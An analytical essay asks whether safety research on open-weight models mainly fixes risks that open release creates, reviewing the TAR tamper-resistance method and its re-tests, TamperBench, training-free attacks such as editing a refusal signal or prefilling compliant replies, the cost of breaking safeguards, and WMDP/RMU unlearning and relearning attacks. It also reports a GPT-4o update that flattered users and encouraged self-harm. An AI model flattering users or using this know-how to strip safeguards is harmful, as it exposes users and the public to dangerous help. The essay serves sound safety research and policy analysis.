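# Does open-weight safety research mainly address risks that open release creates?

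## The objection and how to test it

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed-weight, meaning the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests to the model through a service. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", since most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI.

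Developers who publish weights often say this helps safety research because people outside the company can study the model directly. Critics reply that much of this research repairs a problem that publication created. How far the critics are right depends on how developers make models safe and what happens to those safeguards once the weights are public.

### Safeguards inside and around the weights

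A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the weights. Refusal training, for instance, shows a model many harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests on its own. Other safeguards are part of the service that runs the model, such as filters that scan requests and replies, staff who watch for misuse, and rules that let the company close an account.

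Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer enforce safeguards that sit outside them. The developer can ship a filter with the weights, but users can choose not to run it, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call disabling it trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer also can't monitor use, because it no longer sees the requests. To survive release, a safeguard therefore has to be in the weights themselves, which is the starting point of the essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.

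The inner safeguards last only slightly longer. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on new data. People often do it for innocent reasons, such as improving a model in a language its developer neglected. But if the new data show the model complying with harmful requests, the model gradually stops refusing them. Researchers call this tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguards fail. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that gets past a safeguard and leaves it in place, and both open and closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. Tampering works well against refusal training because that training changes behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. This is one of the main points of The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers.

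Casper and colleagues report that, in outside tests, the best defensive training withstands several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the weights. They say an attacker with enough data and enough steps can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this difficult. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had already fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

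A developer also can't take back an open release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and hoped that people switched. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says there is no "undo" function. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse that.

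### The objection in steps

No single author appears to have set out the whole objection in print. Part of the reason may be that few people want to lead the case against open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written a month after large technology companies signed a letter in favour of them, the blogger Scott Alexander asks who leads the other side and answers that "nobody's admitted to it". Most AI safety organisations, he adds, have stayed neutral. The objection therefore turns up in pieces, which fit together like this:

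1. People who favour release count safety research among its benefits.
2. Much of that research defends models against tampering.
3. Tampering takes access to the weights, and outsiders have that access because the developer published them.
4. So that part of the research limits a harm that release brought about, and it is no benefit of release.

Several sources say that open weights benefit safety research. Tse and colleagues list alignment research (on making models do what their developers intend), interpretability research (on what happens inside a model) and independent checking of developers' claims as benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that open release lets more people evaluate a model and test it for vulnerabilities. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which calls it irresponsible to release models that could create weapons of mass destruction,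 says that publishing weights "can even advance AI safety research". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, says that open weights allow people to develop safeguards, among other things.

Some of these claims lose their conditions when cited. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The Report limits this view to models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and makes it depend on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

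There is decent but limited support for treating "safety research" on open-weight models as "defence against tampering". Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards for these models into five groups, three of which concern tampering: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training models to resist modification, and testing what a model can do after somebody has modified it. The other two, staged release and methods for tracing where copies of a model have gone, would also have little use if nobody published weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, one of the better-known papers on resisting modification, gives its purpose as "enabling the safe release of open-weight LLMs", a clear sign that the work takes release for granted.

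But Casper and colleagues chose their groups for having distinct implications for open-weight models, so the survey necessarily covers problems that come with open weights. It leaves out the interpretability work, audits and replications that also use public models. It therefore shows what research on open-weight safeguards is about, but not how much of the safety research made possible by public weights falls into that category. The word "much" in the objection should be read with that limit in mind.

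The premise that tampering requires access to the weights is the least secure of the four. *The Open-Weight Problem* lists users' inability to fine-tune safeguards away as a property of closed models. But Casper and colleagues mention in a footnote that several of the tampering papers they cite carried out their attacks through fine-tuning services, which fine-tune a developer's closed model on a customer's data without handing over the weights. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and then tamper with it.

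*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* comes closest to stating the objection's conclusion outright. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who want open release to go well, write in it that developers serious about openness "must match their commitment to releasing models with equal commitment to making them safe". On this view, publishing a model obliges its developer to do safeguard research, which makes that research a burden of open release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a different doubt in his answer to the open letter, where he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The objection would stand even if open weights made them much easier to develop.

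### The accounting

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model. If the model stays closed, it adds no harm of the kind at issue. If the developer publishes it, some people will tamper with it, adding 10 units of expected harm. Researchers then use the public weights to develop a defence that reduces the expected harm to 7 units.

If the developer publishes, the world is 7 units worse off than if it doesn't, even after the researchers save 3 units. Advocates of release point to that saving, and the researchers deserve credit for it, but it exists only if the developer publishes.

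In general terms, let R be the harm that release adds, M the part of it that research removes, and B all the other benefits of release. The net value of release, compared with staying closed, is

B − (R − M).

M cannot be larger than R, because research cannot remove more release-created harm than there is. So if B is zero, the best possible result is zero, and even a perfect defence against tampering would only make the world as safe as it would have been with closed weights.

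The research is still relevant to the decision. Suppose release also brings benefits worth 8 units, such as cheaper services and research unrelated to tampering.

| Invented example | Other benefits | Harm added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release, no defence against tampering | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Release, with the defence | 8 | 7 | +1 |

Here the defence turns a bad release into a good one, but the reason for releasing is still the benefit of 8. Putting the harm at 7 and also listing "safety research" as a benefit worth 3 counts the 3 units of prevented harm twice, which gives a net value of 4 instead of the correct 1.

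If the same research also reduces harm from systems that would have existed anyway, such as closed models with fine-tuning services, that reduction is a full benefit and belongs in the formula as a separate term alongside B. Most of the disagreement about particular lines of research is about whether this term is large, small or zero.

Two things could make the saving smaller than the example suggests. It arrives only if developers use the defences. Casper and colleagues went through the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of open language models from 2025, one per organisation, and found no mention of tamper-resistant training in any of them. One, gpt-oss, came with a report on tampering tests. (Silence in the documentation does not prove that a developer did nothing, as they note.)

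The saving may also shrink with time, because the weights stay public while the computing needed to break a safeguard gets cheaper. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives a rough calculation of how fast. If hardware and algorithms together cut the effective cost of computing by about 4.2 times a year, a safeguard must cost roughly $700,000 to break today to still cost more than $10,000 in three years. With hardware progress alone, at about 1.4 times a year, it must cost about $27,000 today. The gap between the two figures shows how uncertain the estimate is, but both rates favour the attacker. In the invented example, the 7 would rise back towards 10.

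### Two conclusions that people run together

The objection supports the claim that this research is no reason to release a model, but not the claim that the research is unnecessary. Once a developer has published a capable model, the harm is there and nobody can recall the copies, so work that reduces the harm is about as necessary as any safety work. Someone who thinks the release was a mistake has, if anything, more reason to want the defence.

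Some readers will make the opposite mistake and infer that because the research is valuable, the release that prompted it was valuable too. Tse and colleagues avoid this. They list four categories of benefits, then add that these "do not by themselves determine" whether a developer should release any particular frontier model.

One attempt to weigh the harms and benefits of open release shows on which side different kinds of research belong. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considered models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that releasing their weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, though he stressed how uncertain the figure was. He still thought the benefits were probably larger, mainly because open weights help researchers outside AI companies reduce the risk that humans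 lose control of much more powerful systems later. He would not campaign for such releases, which he described as a large tax in blood for an uncertain gain.

Greenblatt's numbers are all open to doubt, but he separates benefits from precautions correctly. The research he counts as a benefit of release requires the freedom to fine-tune a model, versions of it that do not refuse, and access to its internal activity. He treats filtering virology out of the training data as a precaution that companies owe the public if they release a model, and does not count it as a benefit. The objection therefore does not apply to arguments like his, only to those that count the precaution as a benefit.

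### Three meanings of "closed"

All of this compares release with a world in which the weights "stayed closed", and that phrase can describe at least three different worlds.

In one of them, this developer keeps its weights private while others go on publishing theirs. A company deciding whether to release a single model faces this comparison. Tampering continues, because people can use other developers' models. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, and Casper subtitled his talk "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". In the invented example, one more release might then add 1 or 2 units of harm, where the first would have added 10. Research on tampering is plainly needed in this case, but this developer's release deserves little credit for it, since researchers could have used the other public models.

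A law or an agreement among companies might stop all developers near the frontier from releasing open weights. Greenblatt's estimate uses this scenario as its baseline and also assumes good safeguards on the closed models. Older open models would still be in circulation, but an outsider who wanted to tamper with the most capable systems would need a fine-tuning service or stolen weights.

On the strictest reading, weights never leave their developers' hands, even by theft. The premise about access is nearly true only on this reading, and fine-tuning services remain an exception. This reading assumes that weights are secure as well as unreleased, and developers cannot make them secure simply by deciding to. The open letter's signatories give the danger of a breach as one reason not to rely on closed models alone. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* likewise treats a possible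 leak as a reason to build safeguards into models that developers intend to keep closed.

The objection is therefore strongest in the world that would be hardest to bring about. This doesn't refute it, because a developer can have good reason to think its own weights are safe, and keeping them closed reduces the number of people who can tamper with them, even if not to zero. It does mean that two people can agree on every technical fact about a piece of research and still disagree about it, because each has a different closed-weight world in mind.

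### The counterfactual test

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by "marginal" risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk relative to what already exists, such as closed models or other technologies. The counterfactual test makes the same kind of comparison for research. Would the work be needed, or useful, if the weights had stayed closed?

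Work is needed in a closed world if the problem it addresses would exist there too. It is useful if its results would help with some other problem there, even if the original one had disappeared. A method can be useful without being needed, and either judgment may depend on what "closed" means, so each assessment has to specify the closed world. Work that is neither needed nor useful in that world belongs entirely in M, the part of the formula that can never raise the total above zero.

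Passing the test does not show that the research happened because of open release, since the researchers might have done the same work without public weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* discusses structured access, in which outsiders work with a model through a channel that the developer controls, as a less risky way to share a model. Greenblatt concedes that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access. Research can therefore be valuable whether or not weights are released and still be a weak argument for releasing them.

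The survey by Casper and colleagues covers tracing methods, some of which reconstruct from the weights alone which model a copy descends from. If one developer stays closed while others publish, these methods are still needed to trace the public copies. If nobody near the frontier publishes, there is little left to trace apart from older models, though a related test, which tells whether two models come from independent training runs, might still help a developer show that a suspicious model is a stolen copy of its own. If weights never leave their developers at all, the methods are neither needed nor of much use.

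## Training a model to resist tampering: the TAR method and its re-tests

The objection fits tamper-resistant training better than it fits most other safety research, because its developers designed it for models with published weights. In August 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, from several American universities and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted to protect a released model's safeguards from attackers who download the weights and try to fine-tune the safeguards away. They also had a legal concern. Tort law expects developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so a company might be liable if its public model is easy to turn to harmful ends.

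TAR is meant to resist an attacker with a limited budget, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. It is not meant to stop jailbreaks, or anyone who could afford a large share of the original training cost, since such a person could train a model without safeguards from the start.

### How the training works

The first of TAR's two stages puts an ordinary safeguard into the model. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a form of unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. They trained the model until its internal activity on dangerous text looked like random noise. This alone lowered its score on a test of hazardous biology to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But fine-tuning attacks easily brought the knowledge back, raising the average score to 62%.

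In the second stage, the developer trains the model against simulations of those attacks, using one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the current weights on dangerous text for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how much dangerous knowledge the copy has recovered, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times for dangerous knowledge, using several attacks.

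In slightly simplified notation, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

a · E[T(θ′)] + b · K(θ), where θ′ = attack(θ).

θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. T measures how far the attack succeeded, so a low T means the attacked model is still useless on dangerous text. K measures damage to ordinary ability by adding the model's prediction errors on harmless text to the squared distance between its internal activity on that text and its activity before the second stage. a and b set how much each goal counts.

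The choice of T matters a lot. An attacker trains the model to make fewer prediction errors on dangerous text, so Tamirisa and colleagues tried training it to make more. Its errors rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and then fell as usual. They got better results with entropy, which is highest when a model gives every possible next word the same probability. Training for high entropy after the attack kept the simulated attacker's errors high for all 64 steps.

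The developer also needs to know how a small change in θ would alter the outcome of a 64-step attack, but calculating this exactly takes too much computing for a model with billions of weights. In TAR, the developer approximates the answer by calculating the correction at the attacked weights, θ′, and applying it to θ as if the two were the same point. To save more computing, the developer also treats each intermediate stage of a 64-step attack as a shorter attack.

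### The first results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in three domains: biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous expertise. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad academic exam, leaving out the subjects closest to the restricted domain. They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other domains. The attacks used different data and training settings, and most were 500 steps long.

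| Domain | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | General ability, no defence | General ability, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The four other defences tested in biology all ended with dangerous knowledge between 61% and 66% after the attacks, so TAR was a large improvement by this measure. However, it reduced general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points. This trade-off can be adjusted somewhat. With *a* set to 1 instead of 4 in biology, general ability fell only to 62.5%, but the attacks brought dangerous knowledge back to 39.9%.

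Users of an open model also want to fine-tune it for their own purposes, and TAR still allows this to some extent. Fine-tuning the biology-restricted model on economics texts raised its economics score by 5 points and its hazardous biology score by only 2. Users have to keep the restricted subject out of their data, or the resulting model may perform badly.

The averages in the table overstate TAR's protection against an attacker who can pick the best of 26 attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection was uneven against kinds of fine-tuning that need less compute and change only a small part of the model, and that it depended on which attacks the rehearsal had included. One type of attack brought the biology score back to 58.7% when they left it out of the rehearsal and to 29.7% when they included it. They reasonably took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as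 they find them, but developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

The TAR paper also tests the method on refusal training. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests got through, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Few developers would release a dangerous model because of an 8.6-point improvement.

### Running the same attacks again

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues examined TAR and a related defence called RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They used the published models and the original code, and at first changed almost nothing except the random order of the attacker's training data.

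Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had brought the biology score back to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best of the five runs for each attack passed 60%, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker could therefore defeat the safeguard by retrying a few times. RepNoise had the same weakness, and slightly different training settings made the attacks on TAR succeed more reliably.

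Under some settings, TAR made the attacker's training unstable in its first steps, and the resulting large, erratic updates probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. More stable training largely avoided the problem. At least part of TAR's protection therefore came from this instability, and much less came from making the knowledge hard to recover.

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in response. They traced part of the discrepancy to a bug in a widely used software library, which had made their test attacks use only data orders that also occurred during the defensive training. With the bug fixed, they reported that protection held consistently for 500 steps and varied from run to run at around 1,000. They now claim resistance to "hundreds" of steps.

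Qi and colleagues also tested TAR's side effects. The model lost about 11 points on MMLU, much as the original paper had reported. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It often produced nonsense when it had to write out an answer, even to questions such as "What is microbiology?", and a multiple-choice test like MMLU is poorly suited to reveal this. It also complied more often with other harmful requests, with the rate rising from 22.2% to 32.2% on one benchmark, possibly because the new training had eroded the old refusal training.

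These figures come from the second published TAR model. The first kept more biology knowledge than the original tests suggested, and scored above 45% when questions came in Llama's usual chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues found biology material in the data they had used to preserve general ability, removed it and retrained the model. The retrained model no longer had that weakness, but it handled harmless biology much worse than the first.

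Qi and colleagues allowed that TAR might still make attacks harder in some cases, and they asked researchers to say precisely what a defence resists, as ratings for safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Rated this way, TAR would withstand about 500 steps of the kinds of fine-tuning that Tamirisa and colleagues tried, with exceptions.

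### Tests on many models

The dispute over TAR could have been about one flawed method. In a broader comparison, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. They tried 40 versions of each attack on each model. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how far the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general exam, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use.

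All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. This is probably the research behind press reports in August 2026 that people can alter any open model without loss of ability, because the claim matches and Hossain and colleagues presented the work that month at KDD, a data-mining conference. Their findings are a little narrower than those reports. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights. Larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with, but were covered only in preliminary runs. "Without loss" meant a loss of no more than a tenth on one exam. The researchers also tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, not models that never learned the dangerous material.

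TAR did slightly better than most of the defences. The model its inventors published had a worst-case score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without a defence. But TAR had lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, mostly because the model gave wrong answers and partly because it failed to answer in the requested format. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR into three models themselves, it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in one and had no effect in the other two.

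They then weakened the attack to at most 64 steps on data containing only 2% harmful examples, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. A version of TAR reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.39 to 0.22 on one model, and a defence called Booster reduced it from 0.56 to 0.07 on another. Both defences still failed against the full-strength attack.

Comparing a model only before and after an attack can hide how its safeguard fails. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, records a model's behaviour throughout the attacker's fine-tuning and combines the results into one measure of resistance.

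### Attacks that need no training

TAR trains a model to resist fine-tuning, but someone who has the weights can attack the model without fine-tuning it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two such attacks on the refusal version of TAR and on SEAM, a defence that makes a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. One attack edits out an internal signal that accompanies refusal, and the other supplies the opening words of a compliant reply. Both were already well known, but no one had tried them systematically on these defences.

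On one benchmark, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the editing attack raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. TAR resisted the attack better here, but it also cut the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%.

The figures for TAR need some caution. On another benchmark, Kuo and colleagues give the editing attack's success rate as 33% in one table and 77% in another. In a separate experiment on the first benchmark, the rate was 83% instead of 26%. They also retrained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 64, and training against shorter attacks gives weaker protection. The result for SEAM is more solid, since the attack's success rate rose above 70% on all three benchmarks.

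Their explanation is that these defences train a model to withhold knowledge without removing it. An attacker then only has to get past the refusal, and fine-tuning is just one way to do that. A defence they designed against the editing attack reduced its success but did not eliminate it.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a similar weakness in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one that had safety built into its first stage of training. Manipulating the models' prompts or internal activity substantially raised the rate of harmful answers, again without any training. The study did not test TAR, so it is more evidence against the general approach than against TAR.

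### What it costs to break a safeguard

Casper and colleagues report that defences withstood no more than several hundred training steps in outside tests, and the re-tests fit this limit. Developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the need to gather suitable training data would deter attackers.

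*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives a similar estimate, about $200 for 10,000 steps on a model with 7 billion weights. A later method, which keeps dangerous text out of the training data, withstands an attack of that length. At the same price per step, the 500 steps that TAR withstands would cost about $10, although steps vary in size. Attackers need skill as well as computing, but according to the essay, capable AI agents are reducing the skill that tampering takes.

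Larger models might be more expensive to break. The essay models the cost as

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights, N is the size of the larger model and k says how quickly the cost grows with size. If k is 1, a model with ten times as many weights costs ten times as much to break. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, a safeguard on a model with 700 billion would need a k of about 1.07 to still cost more than $10,000 to break after three years of cheaper hardware. If algorithms go on improving as well, it would need about 1.8. The essay found no published measurements of k, and gives reasons to expect less than 1, since larger models learn from fewer examples and may work out missing knowledge from related material.

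The cost of training a comparable model from scratch also limits how much protection any safeguard can give. If breaking the safeguard costs more than that, an attacker will train a new model instead, and training is getting cheaper too.

### Who would need TAR if the weights stayed closed

If one developer keeps its weights private while others publish theirs, the others still need something like TAR, but the first developer gets little benefit from it.

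Defences like TAR might be useful even if no developer near the frontier released its weights. Qi and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models too, and they think the lessons of their re-tests may carry over. Hossain and colleagues also consider defences of this type relevant to closed models offered through a service. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), however, says that attacks on weights and internal activity apply "exclusively to open-weight models", because users of closed models can reach neither. On that view, nobody would need TAR if frontier models stayed closed.

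But a closed developer has other options. Hossain and colleagues distinguish between hardening a model before fine-tuning, as TAR does, intervening during fine-tuning, and repairing the model afterwards. A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can do all three, and can also inspect customers' data. A developer that publishes the weights can only harden the model beforehand, so TAR is most valuable to such developers.

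A company that offers fine-tuning might still want a hardened model as an extra layer of protection. It can limit the number of training steps and screen out most harmful examples, so the attacks it faces may resemble the weakened one in the TamperBench experiments, where tuned defences helped somewhat. But the loss of general ability is a serious obstacle, because a company that sells access to its model has little reason to accept a collapse in maths and programming to stop customers whose data it can already check.

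The risk of theft is a better reason for closed developers to use TAR, since a thief with a copy of the weights is in the same position as someone who downloaded open ones. How much a developer should give up for that protection depends on how likely theft is, and on whether resisting several hundred steps of fine-tuning would hinder anyone able to steal the weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues name no closed developer that uses TAR, and it is unclear whether any does. The documentation that Casper and colleagues checked gives little sign that even developers of open models are adopting it.

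In the first section's accounting, TAR's benefit falls almost entirely under M, the release-created harm that research removes, and the re-tests suggest that this M is small. TAR also reduces B, the other benefits of release, because the published model is worse at ordinary work. In the invented example, the defence left B at 8 and made release worth +1. If it also reduced B to 5, release would be worth −2, the same as with no defence.

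The methods for testing TAR apply to closed models better than TAR itself does. Testers need to repeat attacks with different random seeds and check a defence on tasks its designers didn't choose. Qi and colleagues suggest that some of their advice applies to safety tests before any model's deployment, and a closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its model could use it too.

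## Unlearning: the WMDP benchmark and whether removed knowledge returns

The first stage of TAR removes chosen knowledge by unlearning. The objection applies less to unlearning than to TAR, because researchers first worked on unlearning for reasons unrelated to published weights or dangerous knowledge.

### Deleting personal data

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to delete their data. Deleting the stored file may not be enough if the company has trained a model on it, because the model may have memorised data that an attacker might extract. According to *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), these laws imply that the model's owner should remove the person's data from the training set, even if customers only use the model as a hosted service.

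The surest way to remove the influence of particular data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, which is slow and expensive. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Cao and Yang with the first alternative, published in 2015. In their method, the model depends on its training data only through a small number of sums, so the owner can delete a record by updating the sums. A later method, from *Machine Unlearning* (2019), splits the training data into parts, trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the small model trained on it. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining on two simple tasks and 1.36 times faster on a harder one.

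Unlearning for privacy easily passes the counterfactual test. A company with a closed model gets the same deletion requests, and can honour them more fully because a company that has published its weights cannot recall the copies.

The privacy work also required that an unlearned model be indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. This standard is hard to meet for large language models because retraining them is so expensive. *SoK* (2025), an overview of privacy technology, extends the right to deletion to these models, but in practice developers mostly have to adjust the existing weights and hope that the result is close enough.

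### The WMDP questions and RMU

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge. AI companies kept most of their own tests for such knowledge private, so the team spent over $200,000 on a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Later researchers used these questions to score TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa, a member of the team, went on to introduce.

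A public test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is a component of it. For instance, questions about research on enhanced pathogens stand in for knowledge of how to develop new viruses. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that experts flagged as sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may answer the questions correctly and still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

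The unlearning method in the same paper is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It is a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text and preserves it on other text. In simplified notation, the developer adjusts the weights to minimise

average over hazardous text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over harmless text of ‖h − h₀‖².

Here h is the model's internal activity at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's activity at the same layer. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, c sets how large the activity should become, and α sets the weight on preserving other abilities. The first term pushes activity on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers process poorly. The second penalises any change in activity on harmless text.

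Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers. Their hazardous text came from the biology papers used to write the test questions and from cybersecurity documents on GitHub, and their harmless text came from Wikipedia. They did not train on the test questions themselves, because they wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the added safety would justify the loss of general ability.

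| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General ability (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi, 34 billion weights | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so most of the measured hazardous knowledge seemed to be gone. Average scores for general ability fell by two points or less, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply because RMU could not separate these subjects from closely related hazardous material.

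Li and colleagues also tried to recover the removed knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read answers from the model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. In a test with one biology question and one cybersecurity question, an automated search for jailbreaks broke the undefended Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. Li and colleagues added that, because the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

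### Which deployment RMU was for

Li and colleagues present unlearning mainly as a tool for closed models. In their account, a company serves a model to users, some of whom try to jailbreak it or add harmful knowledge through the company's fine-tuning service. The company applies unlearning before it serves the model, and can do so both before and after a customer fine-tunes it. If a user then gets past the refusals, the model should lack the dangerous knowledge.

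The plan would also give vetted users the full model. Virologists and security professionals need some of the knowledge that RMU removes, so the company would check who they are and what they want before giving them access. Only a closed developer can do this. If a developer publishes only the unlearned weights, virologists get a model that lacks some of the knowledge they need. If it publishes the full weights too, anyone can use them, so the unlearning offers no protection.

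Li and colleagues focus less on open release. They suggest that unlearning could remove hazardous knowledge from a model before release, so that people who build on it don't inherit that knowledge by accident. But they say their method does not stop anyone from restoring the knowledge in an open model, and they leave that problem to future work.

Two years later, Casper and colleagues grouped unlearning with tamper-resistant training. A critic who knew only their survey would reasonably think unlearning was meant to address risks that open release creates.

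### Hidden or removed

If someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on virology papers and it can answer virology questions again, either the knowledge was still in the weights or the papers taught it afresh. Researchers can therefore treat relearning, the return of supposedly removed knowledge after a little further training, as evidence that the model had kept the knowledge only when the new training could not have taught the answers.

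Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, dealt with this mainly by using attacks that leave the weights unchanged or that fine-tune on small or unrelated datasets. They tested the published RMU version of Zephyr and two versions they made. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method that trains a model away from given answers. The other had ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous topics. The table gives scores on the hazardous biology questions, on which the unprotected model scored 64.4%.

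| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Text added before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Editing internal activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU, the method made for this purpose, was undone most completely. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge that returned must have survived in the weights. After 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models had recovered fully. NPO withstood most of the attacks better than the other methods, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU.

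The study also explains why RMU had looked so strong against automated jailbreaks. The standard search method works poorly when a model's internal activity is noisy, and RMU makes it very noisy. The search therefore failed for reasons that had little to do with whether the knowledge was still there, much as unstable training had made TAR look stronger than it was. When Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU, it worked.

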